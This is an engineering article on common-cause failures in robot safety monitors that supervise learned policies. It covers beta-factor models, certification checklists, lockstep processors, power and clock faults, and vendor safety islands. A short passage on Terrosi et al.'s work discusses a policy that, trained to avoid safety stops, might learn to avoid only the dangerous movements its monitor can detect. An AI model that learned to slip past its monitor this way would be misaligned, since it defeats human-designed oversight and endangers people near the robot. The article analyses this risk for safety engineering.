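| 10% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |

The PFH rises above the PL e range when β exceeds about 7%. At 10%, shared causes account for 86% of the PFH. Raising the diagnostic coverage from 90% to 99% would then lower the PFH only from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, because in this formula diagnostics reduce only the contribution from separate failures.

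The test interval has little effect on the PFH as long as it is short. At a β of 2%, testing monthly instead of hourly would add about 2% to the PFH, while testing annually would add 22%.

The formula overestimates the risk from shared failures, since it treats all of them as dangerous even if a test would catch some in time. Rausand and Lundteigen use a separate factor, β_D, for shared failures that tests can detect. ISO says that the IEC 62061 equations can give very conservative results for two channels with tests. ISO's own formulas use Markov models, which follow a system through states such as "both channels working" and "one failed undetected". They also exclude soft errors, which are temporary changes to stored bits that leave the hardware undamaged, from the shared failure rate.

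Builders may choose between such methods. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), a draft of the current IEC 62061, puts the calculation methods in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. Anyone who uses the formula in a safety case should check it against the consolidated edition from IEC (2026), which includes amendments from 2024 and 2026.

### Scoring the protection against common causes

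At one in 5,000 years, shared failures are too rare for any manufacturer to find β by counting them, so the standards use questionnaires. The one in Annex F of ISO 13849-1 awards points for measures that make shared failures less likely. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list these measures as follows.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
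| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure, overcurrent and similar stresses | 15 |
| Well-tried components, chosen with attention to ambient conditions | 5 |
| A failure analysis whose results the designers have used | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintainers in common-cause failures | 5 |
| A check of immunity to electromagnetic interference | 25 |
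| Immunity to heat, shock, vibration, humidity and similar influences | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

The monitor needs at least 65 points. Festo says that each measure earns all its points or none. Suppose the example monitor has two identical processors, so it earns no points for diversity, but its builder has taken every other measure. It scores 80. If the two signal paths share a cable for part of their length, the score falls to 65, which is still enough. If the builder had also not done the vibration and humidity tests, the score would be 55, which is too low.

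According to ISO, the PFH table in ISO 13849-1 assumes a β of 2% and a life of 20 years throughout. A monitor that scores 65 points therefore has the same β as one that scores 100, even if the first has identical channels in a shared cable and the second has different, separate channels.

IEC 61508-6 bases the estimate of β on a checklist, which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as having 37 questions. Of these, 20 concern physical design, 3 analysis, 10 people and procedures, and 4 the environment. Each "yes" adds to two scores, X and Y, and their sum determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as contactors. To find β_D, the value for failures that the diagnostics can detect, the designer first multiplies the X total by Z + 1, where Z comes from another table. With an X total of 30, a Y total of 25 and a Z of 1, the score for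 β is 55 and the score for β_D is 85. IEC 62061 has a simpler checklist that gives a similar range.

In the example, raising β from 0.5% to 10% would raise the shared failure rate from 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the checklist answers can affect the rate more than the quality of the parts does. Rausand and Lundteigen list several criticisms of the IEC 61508 checklist. Many questions are ambiguous even to designers, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". The scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and the standard doesn't explain them. Diversity earns many points, although some industries avoid it because using different equipment adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely. Improving one or two answers leaves β unchanged, so designers have little reason to make small improvements.

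Humphreys's older checklist, from 1987, has eight factors, each graded from a (worst) to e (best). β is the sum of their scores divided by 50,000, so any change in grade changes it. Grade a throughout gives a β of 30%, and grade c throughout gives 1.75%. If the separation between the channels then drops from c to a, β rises to 6.3%. These scores also come from expert judgement, so the finer scale doesn't guarantee accuracy.

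Other researchers have changed the model itself. The basic beta-factor model gives the same shared failure rate whether a system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) adds a factor that depends on the arrangement. This helps with larger groups of sensors but changes nothing for two channels, because a shared failure disables both in either model. The binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen trace to Vesely in 1977, instead assumes that random shocks hit the whole system and each channel has a certain chance of surviving. If that chance is 50%, a shock disables both channels only a quarter of the time.

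Failures with a shared cause can also occur at different times. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks from growing stresses such as heat or humidity. If a hot cabinet disables one channel at 10:00 and the other at 10:20, a test run every minute would detect the first failure and stop the arm before the second. A voltage surge disables both channels at once, before a test can stop the arm. Frequent tests can therefore help one monitor much more than another with the same β.

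The other questionnaires, like Annex F, rate only the redundant channels inside the monitor. The example monitor therefore scores 80 on Annex F whether the policy runs in another building or on the same processor as the monitor.

### How often the arm exceeds a limit unstopped

The β-factor model doesn't work with the task controller and the monitor as its two channels, because their failure rates are too different. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a version for channels with different failure rates that uses the geometric mean, but they warn that the results may be unrealistic unless the rates are of similar size. If the policy breaks the speed limit once an hour and the monitor fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the geometric mean is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A β of 2% would then give 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ shared failures per hour, which is impossible because it is 63 times the monitor's total failure rate.

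A better calculation follows the order of events. The monitor fails without anyone noticing, and the next time the policy breaks a limit, the arm doesn't stop. If μ is the monitor's PFH, d the rate at which the policy breaks the limit and T the monitor's life, the average rate of these unstopped violations is:

R = μ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)]

The term in square brackets is the fraction of monitor failures that are followed by a violation before the end of the monitor's life. The formula counts at most one accident per monitor failure, on the assumption that the operator repairs the monitor after an accident. It also counts every unstopped violation as an accident, although often nobody would be near the arm. For a monitor with a PFH of 10⁻⁷ and a life of 20 years, the formula gives the following rates.

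| How often the policy breaks the limit | Unstopped violations (per hour) |
|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Once a year | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Once in 20 years | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Once in 100 years | 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the policy breaks the limit more than about once a year, the accident rate is almost the same as the monitor's PFH. Retraining a policy so that it breaks the limit once a month instead of once an hour may prevent many production stops, but it hardly reduces accidents of this kind. The accident rate is much lower only if the policy breaks the limit less than about once in the monitor's lifetime.

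Process plants often use another measure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function doesn't work when it is needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for two channels when either one is enough. With the example's figures, a β of 2% and no proof tests for 20 years, the probability is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying it by one violation per hour overstates the accident rate, because it counts every violation during the years a failed monitor might remain in service, although the first would reveal the failure. The result would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, more than 7,000 times the PFH of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

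So far, the calculation assumes that the monitor and the task controller fail separately. Now suppose they share a clock that sometimes runs too fast, so the arm exceeds the limit while the monitor calculates a permitted speed. If this happens once in a million hours and no test detects it, the rates add up:

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The monitor's data sheet still lists a PFH of 10⁻⁷, but the arm now has eleven times as many unstopped violations, which moves the total from the PL d range to the PL c range. In a fleet of a thousand arms running continuously, the expected number rises from about 0.9 to 9.6 a year. A monitor ten times as reliable would lower the total only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. A separate clock check that catches 99% of the faults in time would lower it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

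The result is much the same if the shared fault disables the monitor without disturbing the arm, because a policy that breaks the limit every hour will soon break it while the monitor is disabled.

Rausand and Lundteigen call this approach explicit modelling. The analyst enters each known shared cause with its own rate and uses a factor such as β for causes without usable data. The entries come from the list of shared elements in the dependent-failure analysis. Some rates will be rough guesses, but the builder can use even these to decide whether to spend money on a better monitor or on a second clock.

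### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

The calculations above deal with hardware that breaks. A monitor can also ship with a programming error, which PFH doesn't cover.

Multiplying two programs' failure probabilities can underestimate the chance that both fail. If two complex programs each fail on one demand in a thousand, they may fail together more often than once in a million, because some situations are difficult for both. Knight and Leveson's experiments with separately written programs suggest that this happens. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to avoid this problem when one of the two channels is very simple.

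They started from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. It has a primary system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system, and either can shut down the reactor. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system's software was free of errors, so the requirement was instead that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system was simple enough that its design might contain no errors.

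Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Their result is:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would always respond.
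2. If B is imperfect, the proof assumes the worst: B fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it, so A's failure on today's demand reveals nothing about it. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The third step would not work if p_B were the probability that B fails on this particular demand. A difficult situation could then raise both failure probabilities at once. The analyst would also need to know how strongly the difficult situations overlap, which is rarely possible.

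The result holds only if the critical properties are the right ones and the two channels share hardly any mechanism. The product also requires known values for p_A and p_B, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can depend on each other. For example, if A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor may also start to doubt B.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels:

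P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B as plausible, cautious values, which give a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C. If P_A and P_B both improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the problem of dependent beliefs in a later paper on nearly perfect channels, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

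The result doesn't cover hardware faults because perfection is a property of a design. Even if a program is flawless, the relay it controls can weld shut. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware out for simplicity and say that the model is easy to extend.

They also adapt the result to a controller that works continuously under a monitor, which is the example arm's arrangement. Adding the monitor's hardware failures gives:

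rate of unstopped violations ≤ M + H + F × P

M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the monitor and the task controller share, and H is the monitor's PFH. F is the rate at which the task controller breaks a limit, and P is the probability that the monitor's design is imperfect. Suppose M is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, H is 10⁻⁷ per hour and P is 10⁻³. For a controller that breaks a limit once in 100,000 hours, F × P is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the total, M + H + F × P, is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a policy that breaks a limit every hour, F × P alone is 10⁻³ per hour.

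That means there is a 99.9% chance that the design never misses a violation and, under the worst-case assumption, a 0.1% chance that it misses all of them. It doesn't mean that each arm will have an accident every 1,000 hours. The first hour of testing would reveal a monitor that misses every violation, so the builder can replace the worst case with test results. If the monitor stops 30,000 representative violations without a miss, the builder can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Using that rate for an imperfect design reduces the term to about 1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a learned policy, the hard part is knowing which violations are representative.

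An aircraft incident shows how the assumptions can fail. In February 2005, two engines of a London-bound Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the computer in charge gave correct commands to the pumps but could not send them over the data bus. A separate device measured the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the warning computer discarded it unless both fuel computers had failed. On the example arm, the same mistake would be a stop signal that works only after the motion controller has reported a fault in itself.

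In the other case, a monitor on an Airbus A300 worked as designed, but the rule it enforced was wrong. Its designers had assumed that an aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees per second and that any higher reading meant faulty data. In May 1997 a stalled aircraft did roll that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Likewise, P for the arm covers errors in enforcing the 250 mm/s limit, but not whether 250 mm/s is slow enough.

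### When a better policy makes the monitor less effective

Builders often assume that a safer policy makes the whole robot safer, or at least no less safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this assumption on a simulated car. A neural network drove the car. A conventional program watched for obstacles with a laser scanner that the network did not use, and braked when it detected an imminent collision.

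The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios (150 trips, each with four levels of traffic and four random variations per level). Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the drives that ended in a crash, letting the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash, to see which crashes it could prevent. They called the share of crashes prevented the monitor's coverage, which is different from diagnostic coverage.

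The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth and most trained one.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

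In all four conditions, the fifth version was safer than the second on its own but crashed more often with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes than the second version alone and 18% more with the monitor. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent.

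An engineer who measured the coverage once and kept using the figure would have missed this. The second version's coverage gives a predicted average of 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth version across the four conditions, 39% below the simulated average of 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network.

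Training didn't always have this effect. With the monitor, the fifth version was still clearly safer than the first, at 0.17 crashes per km against 0.26. The car was far worse than any real product, which gave the researchers enough crashes to count. The test design also excluded crashes caused by unnecessary braking. The researchers present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is.

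A working monitor on the example arm detects a tool speed of 300 mm/s whichever version of the policy caused it, so the effect doesn't weaken the speed limit itself. It does change how much of the total harm the monitor prevents. Suppose an early policy makes 100 dangerous movements in a given period, of which 90 are too fast and 10 slowly crush a hand against a fixture. The monitor stops the fast ones, so 10 remain. A retrained policy makes only 20 dangerous movements, 80% fewer, but 5 are fast and 15 are slow, so 15 remain and the number of injuries rises by half.

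Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make the loss of coverage worse. This matters for the arm because every safety stop interrupts production, so developers have good reason to train a policy to avoid stops. Such a policy might learn to avoid only the dangerous movements that the monitor can detect.

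## Separate processors, power supplies and clocks

How often a shared fault defeats the monitor depends largely on where the builder puts the safety processors and what supplies their power and clock signals. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes three arrangements for a two-channel monitor, ranging from two external safety controllers to none.

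### Three places to put the monitor

In the traditional arrangement, the two safety controllers and the application processor are separate devices. On the example arm, the policy and motion control would run on the application processor, and either safety controller could remove torque. If the application processor crashes or burns out, both safety controllers keep working. All three devices still depend on the cabinet's power supply, its cooling air and the encoders.

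Texas Instruments' *Single integrated safety controller* (2022) moves one of the monitor's two channels onto a core inside the robot's compute or communication processor and leaves the other on a separate device. Damage to that processor can then disable both the task controller and one of the monitor's channels. The separate device must therefore treat a loss of signal from the other channel as a fault. Otherwise the arm would keep operating with only one monitoring channel just when the task controller had become unreliable.

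In Texas Instruments' *Dual integrated safety controllers* (2022), one channel runs inside the compute processor and the other inside the communication processor. This saves board space and the cost of external components. If one chip burns out, only its channel fails, but a fault in a part that feeds both chips can disable both channels at once.

| Arrangement | What the monitor shares with the task controller | Single faults that reach both sides |
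|---|---|---|
| Two external safety controllers | Cabinet supply, cooling air, encoders | A surge that gets past every regulator, an overheated cabinet, a plausible wrong angle |
| One external, one integrated | The same, plus the chip that holds one channel | The same. Failure of that chip also disables the task controller and one channel. |
| Both integrated | The same, plus both chips and often the board's regulators and oscillator | The same. A failed regulator or oscillator that feeds both chips can also disable the task controller and both channels. |

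Integration has advantages besides lower cost. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits Used in Variable Speed Drives* (2016), transistors on a chip are so reliable that using ten times as many can lower the overall PFH if the board then needs fewer components. Combining control and safety in one processor may also reduce the number of processors from three to two, if the safety software is sufficiently independent.

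Texas Instruments lists chip features that help with independence, including isolated power and clock domains for different cores. These domains protect against faults inside the chip, but they help much less if one external oscillator drives every domain and runs at the wrong speed.

### How two processors check each other

Suppose the two safety processors in the example monitor repeat their calculations every 4 ms. In each cycle, both processors:

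1. read the six joint angles through their own input circuits and exchange them;
2. calculate the tool's position and speed and exchange the results;
3. decide whether to permit motion, set their own stop output and read back the other processor's output.

Comparing the processors' calculated speeds can immediately reveal many faults that comparing only their decisions would leave hidden. For example, if a damaged memory cell makes one processor calculate 40 mm/s when the tool is moving at 140 mm/s, both processors still permit motion because both values are below the 250 mm/s limit. Their decisions would differ only once the tool exceeded that limit, which might be months later.

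The two processors never compute exactly the same speed, because they take their readings at slightly different moments. If the readings are 2 ms apart and the tool accelerates at 5 m/s², the results differ by 10 mm/s. A tolerance of 20 mm/s prevents false alarms but can hide a small error in one processor. That error isn't dangerous by itself, since the other processor still stops the arm at the correct limit.

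When two results differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Intel's *Nios® V Processor* notes the same limitation for two processor cores on one chip. An aircraft might need a third computer to identify the wrong result, but a robot arm can stop instead. Texas Instruments adds that the system must stay in its safe state until someone corrects the detected fault.

The processors also need separate ways to stop the arm. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* recommends drawing the final decision as two switches in series, so that opening either one removes power. If both processors instead sent their outputs to one voting circuit, a fault in that circuit could prevent both from stopping the arm.

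Comparing the two channels does not catch errors they share. These can come from a wrong encoder signal, a programming error or a flaw in a shared processor design. Rodrigues, in *Heterogeneous Fault Tolerance Architecture based on Arm and RISC-V Processors*, pairs two different processor designs to address the last problem. Different processors are unlikely to have the same design flaw, but they can still receive the same wrong angle from the encoder.

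### Lockstep cores

In lockstep, two identical cores execute the same program while a hardware circuit compares their outputs at each clock cycle (*FlexStep*, 2025). In the microcontroller described in Microchip's *Dual Core Lockstep*, any difference triggers an immediate reset. Software can also inject an error to check that the comparator still works.

In a lockstep pair, usually only one core controls the memory and outputs, so the other cannot stop the robot by itself. The pair is therefore closer to one thoroughly tested channel than to two separate channels. Texas Instruments describes lockstep as a proven way to achieve high diagnostic coverage.

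In *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment* (2004), Kottke and Steininger point out that the two cores share a piece of silicon, a power supply, a clock generator and their input data. A brief voltage spike might cause the same error in both, and the comparator would find no difference. To make this less likely, they ran one core 1.5 clock cycles behind the other, so that a spike hits the cores at different points in the program. *SafeLS* (2023) describes such staggering as the usual solution.

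Because one core runs behind the other, the leading core can send out a wrong value before the other has produced a result for comparison. Kottke and Steininger therefore hold back every write for two clock cycles, which is 10 ns on a 200 MHz processor and far too short to matter to a moving arm. In their fault-injection experiments, the design detected every stuck-at fault (a signal permanently at 0 or 1) and prevented wrong data from leaving the processor.

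Other designs use different delays. Texas Instruments offsets its cores by two cycles, while Antmicro's *Dual-core lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) describes an open-source core with an adjustable offset. These offsets help mainly against short disturbances. If the shared oscillator runs slow for an hour, both cores use the same wrong time, so their results still match.

Lockstep also needs two cores to do the work of one. *FlexStep* criticises the fixed pairing because it gives every task on those cores the highest level of checking, even when the task doesn't need it. The extra core is easier to justify for a small safety processor than for the large one that runs a policy.

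### Two channels on one chip

Annex E of IEC 61508-2 sets conditions for putting redundant channels on the same chip. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), from the German institute that supported the original proposal for these rules, lists the main ones:

- strict physical separation of the channels into blocks, with a minimum distance between them;
- protection against influence through the power supply, such as a dedicated supply for each block;
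- diagnostic coverage of at least 60% in each channel, with tests that respond to temperature rises from chip defects;
- symmetrical routing of the power lines, and interfaces that don't cross.

IFA says designers must generally analyse common-cause failures before using such a chip, and cannot use one in applications with particularly high risks. According to eeNews Europe's *Functional safety for integrated circuits*, the annex also limits the beta factor between the blocks to less than 25%. This limit is far above the 2% that the ISO 13849-1 table assumes.

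Analog Devices gives the minimum distance between neighbouring blocks on a chip as ten times the smallest dimension in the manufacturing process's design rules, which would be 400 nm for a 40 nm process. Such a gap can prevent a short circuit between the blocks, but heat crosses it easily, so the chip still needs temperature monitoring.

The annex covers only digital circuits. Analog Devices argues that it was written with identical blocks in mind and that its rules may be excessive for blocks with different designs. Heat, static discharge or a supply failure is less likely to affect different circuits in the same way at the same time. As a chip maker, Analog Devices benefits from looser rules, but its technical point is reasonable.

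The annex matters to robot builders because of ISO 13849-2. In the 2012 edition, as quoted by Analog Devices, a single chip is "highly unlikely" to provide the channels needed for Categories 2, 3 or 4 unless it meets Annex E. A supplier who offers a Category 3 monitor on one chip should be able to provide evidence that the chip meets the annex.

eeNews Europe reports that some assessors insist on placing supply monitors and watchdogs outside the chip, although the standard doesn't require it, because these are the diagnostics of last resort. Computer&Automation reports that the planned third edition of IEC 61508 would explicitly warn about using a chip's internal tests to detect its own failures if the manufacturer did not develop the chip to the standard.

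### Power faults

Regulators reduce the example arm's shared 24-volt supply to the few volts the chips need. A regulator can fail so that its input voltage passes straight through. If one 5-volt regulator feeds the motion controller and both safety processors, this failure sends 24 volts to all three. The processors may burn out at once while a damaged output transistor keeps supplying the signal that permits motion.

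Separate regulators confine this failure to one processor, so another can stop the arm. They don't protect against a surge on the 24-volt line that exceeds every regulator's limit. The builder also needs a protective circuit in front of the regulators that can survive the surge long enough to disconnect the supply. Analog Devices recommends an overvoltage and undervoltage monitor for any supply that redundant elements share, and separate supplies where possible.

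A supply voltage that is slightly too low can be more dangerous than no voltage at all. A processor without power stops, and well-designed outputs switch off. At low voltage, the processor may keep running, but its transistors switch more slowly and some calculations may not finish before the next clock tick. Suppose a 3.3-volt chip works reliably down to 3.13 volts, but its reset circuit acts only at 2.9 volts. If an ageing supply drops to 3.0 volts whenever the motors accelerate, the chip keeps running but its results are unreliable. It might read the wrong speed limit from memory just as the arm starts to move quickly. A voltage monitor that switches off the outputs at 3.2 volts would stop the arm before this could happen.

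A ground fault can bypass the monitor without damaging any processor. Suppose the monitor stops the arm by opening a contact between a relay coil and the 0-volt line, which is connected to the metal cabinet. If the wire between the coil and the contact loses its insulation and touches the cabinet, current flows around the open contact and the relay stays on. With the contact on the 24-volt side of the coil, a similar fault would short-circuit the supply, blow a fuse and stop the arm.

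Large currents can also shift the ground voltage. If 20 amperes flow through a shared return wire with a resistance of 0.05 ohms, the two ends of the wire differ by 1 volt. A processor at one end might send 0 volts to mean "stop", but the receiver at the other end would measure 1 volt. If the receiver recognises only voltages below 0.8 volts as "stop", the arm might keep moving.

Galvanic isolation prevents this by sending the signal across an insulating barrier, for example as light or a magnetic field. The two sides then don't need a common ground if their power supplies are also isolated. Analog Devices, which makes digital isolators, says these newer devices are more reliable, faster and more power-efficient than traditional optocouplers, which use light.

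The stop outputs should need power to permit motion, so that a dead supply opens both switches. This does not protect against a signal stuck on. To address that, Kottke and Steininger use two wires for their error signal, which must always carry opposite values and swap them at every check. If the power fails, both wires fall to zero, which counts as an error. If a wire is stuck, the next swap exposes the fault.

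### A clock that is 20% wrong

The monitor uses its clock to calculate speed and to run a watchdog, a timer that resets the processor or stops the arm unless the program regularly restarts the timer. A clock error affects the speed calculation and the watchdog in opposite ways.

As in the earlier example, a shared oscillator that runs 20% fast makes a tool moving at 300 mm/s appear to move at 250 mm/s. If it runs 20% slow, each millisecond the monitor counts lasts 1.25 ms, so the monitor overestimates the speed and the watchdog acts late. The table shows the results for a watchdog set to 100 ms. The last column assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

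| Shared clock | Real tool speed when the monitor calculates 250 mm/s | Real watchdog time | Distance the person walks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 mm/s | 100 ms | 160 mm |
| 20% fast | 300 mm/s | 83 ms | 133 mm |
| 20% slow | 200 mm/s | 125 ms | 200 mm |

The fast clock is dangerous for the speed limit. At 300 mm/s the tool has 44% more kinetic energy than at 250 mm/s and needs 44% more distance to stop at the same deceleration. The slow clock doesn't create this danger, but it delays the watchdog and every other deadline. If the monitor's program hangs, the arm remains unsupervised for 125 ms instead of 100 ms.

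Because the oscillator is shared, a slow clock also slows the arm's planned movement, which offsets some of the delay, but it doesn't slow a person walking towards the arm. If the monitor has its own oscillator and only that one runs slow, the arm keeps its full speed. At 1.75 m/s, the tool would then travel 219 mm before the watchdog acted, compared with 175 mm with a correct clock.

If the shared oscillator stops, a watchdog that uses it also stops and never acts, so the watchdog needs its own clock. Microchip's *AVR SD Microcontroller* describes a device with two watchdogs. One runs on an independent clock and resets the device directly, while the other uses the main clock and counts clock cycles or executed instructions. Separate circuits check whether the main clock has failed or changed frequency. Electronic Design's *Functional-Safety ICs and Reference Design Help Robots Meet IEC 61508*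 describes a family of Texas Instruments controllers that use dual oscillators to detect a missing clock.

An independent watchdog must also have time limits narrow enough to detect a clock error. If the program should restart the watchdog every 10 ms, a processor clock running 20% slow delays the restart to 12.5 ms, and one running 20% fast causes it at 8.3 ms. A watchdog that only requires a restart within 15 ms would accept both, but a window watchdog that accepts restarts only between 9 and 11 ms would reject both and stop the arm.

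Two safety processors with separate oscillators can also check each other's clocks by counting how many of the other's cycles pass in a fixed time. Ordinary quartz oscillators differ by far less than 0.1%, so the processors could stop the arm at a difference of 1% without causing false alarms. This check adds almost no cost to the arrangement with two external safety controllers, as long as the builder doesn't drive both from one oscillator to save a few cents.

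### Heat and electromagnetic interference

Separate clocks and power supplies don't protect devices in the same cabinet from each other's heat. Suppose the air in a cabinet warms by 0.2 °C for every watt used there. Adding a graphics processor that uses 100 watts then raises the air temperature by 20 °C. If the air was at 45 °C, it reaches 65 °C, which is too hot for both safety controllers if they work reliably only up to 60 °C. Their temperature sensors should stop the arm before the air exceeds that limit, and the sensors must not depend on the graphics processor's software.

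Repeated heating and cooling also wears out chips. Analog Devices explains that silicon and the plastic around it expand by different amounts, which can crack the chip or its package. A processor that alternates between running a large policy and idling may go through many such cycles a day, and so would a monitor on the same chip.

Electromagnetic interference often comes from the robot itself, because the drives control motor current by switching it on and off thousands of times a second. A pulse of interference can enter two neighbouring wires at once, and if both carry the "permit motion" signal in the same form, it can create a false signal on both. Kottke and Steininger send interrupt and reset signals to one core normally and to the other in inverted form. A pulse that pushes both wires in the same direction then affects the cores differently, and the comparator detects the difference.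 Shielding and separate cable routes reduce the interference, but only a test with the drives running at full power shows whether they are sufficient.

### What makers of commercial controllers disclose

Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes a monitor built into the robot's controller, with two independent safety channels that monitor each other. The controller also has eight safety inputs and eight safety outputs, all with two channels. TÜV Rheinland, an outside testing organisation, has certified every safety function to PL d, Category 3. The robots' current certificates refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, and Universal Robots aims for certification to the 2025 edition by January 2027.

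Universal Robots uses "independent" in its FAQ to describe how the two safety channels relate to each other. The FAQ doesn't cover how each channel gets its power and clock signals, or which of these it shares with the ordinary motion control. A policy on an outside computer has its own power supply and clock, so it is comparatively easy to separate from the monitor. The manufacturer is responsible for separating the monitor from the motion controller in the same box, and the buyer has to rely on the certificate or ask for more detail.

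Kendrion's *Robotics Safety Architecture* describes a separate safety controller that can monitor robots from different makers with up to nine axes. It receives data from the drives through a safety protocol and can repeat its calculations every 2 ms, during which a tool moving at 1.75 m/s travels 3.5 mm. The separate controller removes the shared processor, but the builder must still supply correct data about the arm's geometry and check what else the safety controller and task controller share.

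### Safety islands in computers for learned policies

Recent robot computers put a small safety processor on the same chip as the hardware that runs the policy. On 22 June, NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, a safety system based on its IGX Thor computer. The Thor chip contains a Functional Safety Island, a redundant set of processors with their own memory. NVIDIA says the island has its own power rail and clocks to make it "maximally independent of other components". A separate safety microcontroller sits on the circuit board outside the chip.

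An earlier NVIDIA brief, from February 2026, shows several ways to divide safety functions and machine control among the microcontroller, the island and the main processors. If a builder puts one channel of the monitor on the island and the other on the microcontroller, the result resembles Texas Instruments' arrangement with one integrated and one external controller. A Thor chip failure could then disable the policy and one channel, but the microcontroller could still stop the arm. If both channels run on the Thor chip, the builder must address the Annex E conditions.

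The island's own power rail protects it from some faults in the main processors' supply. The separate rail doesn't protect against an overheated chip, and a surge at the board's power input might still reach both the island and the microcontroller. The island may also share memory with the main processors. In NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*, which covers the automotive software, the island and the main processors exchange data through a reserved area of shared memory.

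In January, Qualcomm (2026) introduced the Dragonwing IQ10, a competing processor for mobile robots and full-size humanoids. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it runs sensitive software on an isolated set of circuits. Qualcomm calls this an "up to SIL-3 dedicated safety island" in its *IQ10 Series* specifications.

Readers can easily mistake such descriptions for certification. NVIDIA calls its island "SIL 3 capable", but All About Circuits described it as "certified". In June 2026, Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that TÜV SÜD had inspected the Thor chip and certified the basic operating software to ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robot platform for certification readiness. The table separates outside certification from the makers' own claims.

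| Product | Safety rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots' arms | PL d, Category 3 for all safety functions | Certified by TÜV Rheinland |
| Kendrion's safety controller | SIL 3 and PL e | Claim on Kendrion's product page |
| NVIDIA's Thor chip | "Compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 2, and up to SIL 3 for the island | NVIDIA's product brief, with inspection by TÜV Rheinland under way in June 2026 |
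| Qualcomm's IQ10 | "Up to SIL-3" for the island | Qualcomm's product specifications |

Even a safety island certified to SIL 3 would not make the arm's speed limit a SIL 3 function, because the limit on dangerous failures per hour (PFH) covers everything from the encoder to the drive. Analog Devices notes that a single chip may be allotted only 1% of the permitted failure rate, which for SIL 3 would be one dangerous failure per billion hours.

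A builder also needs to check the exact model. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Request for TA1090SA-A1 NDA and datasheet & Functional Safety documents* says that Jetson Thor, a closely related robot computer, does not support functional safety and recommends IGX Thor instead. Another option is to leave the speed limit to separate hardware. Design World's *NEXCOM joins NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* describes plans to combine IGX Thor with motion modules already certified to SIL 2 and PL d, Category 3.

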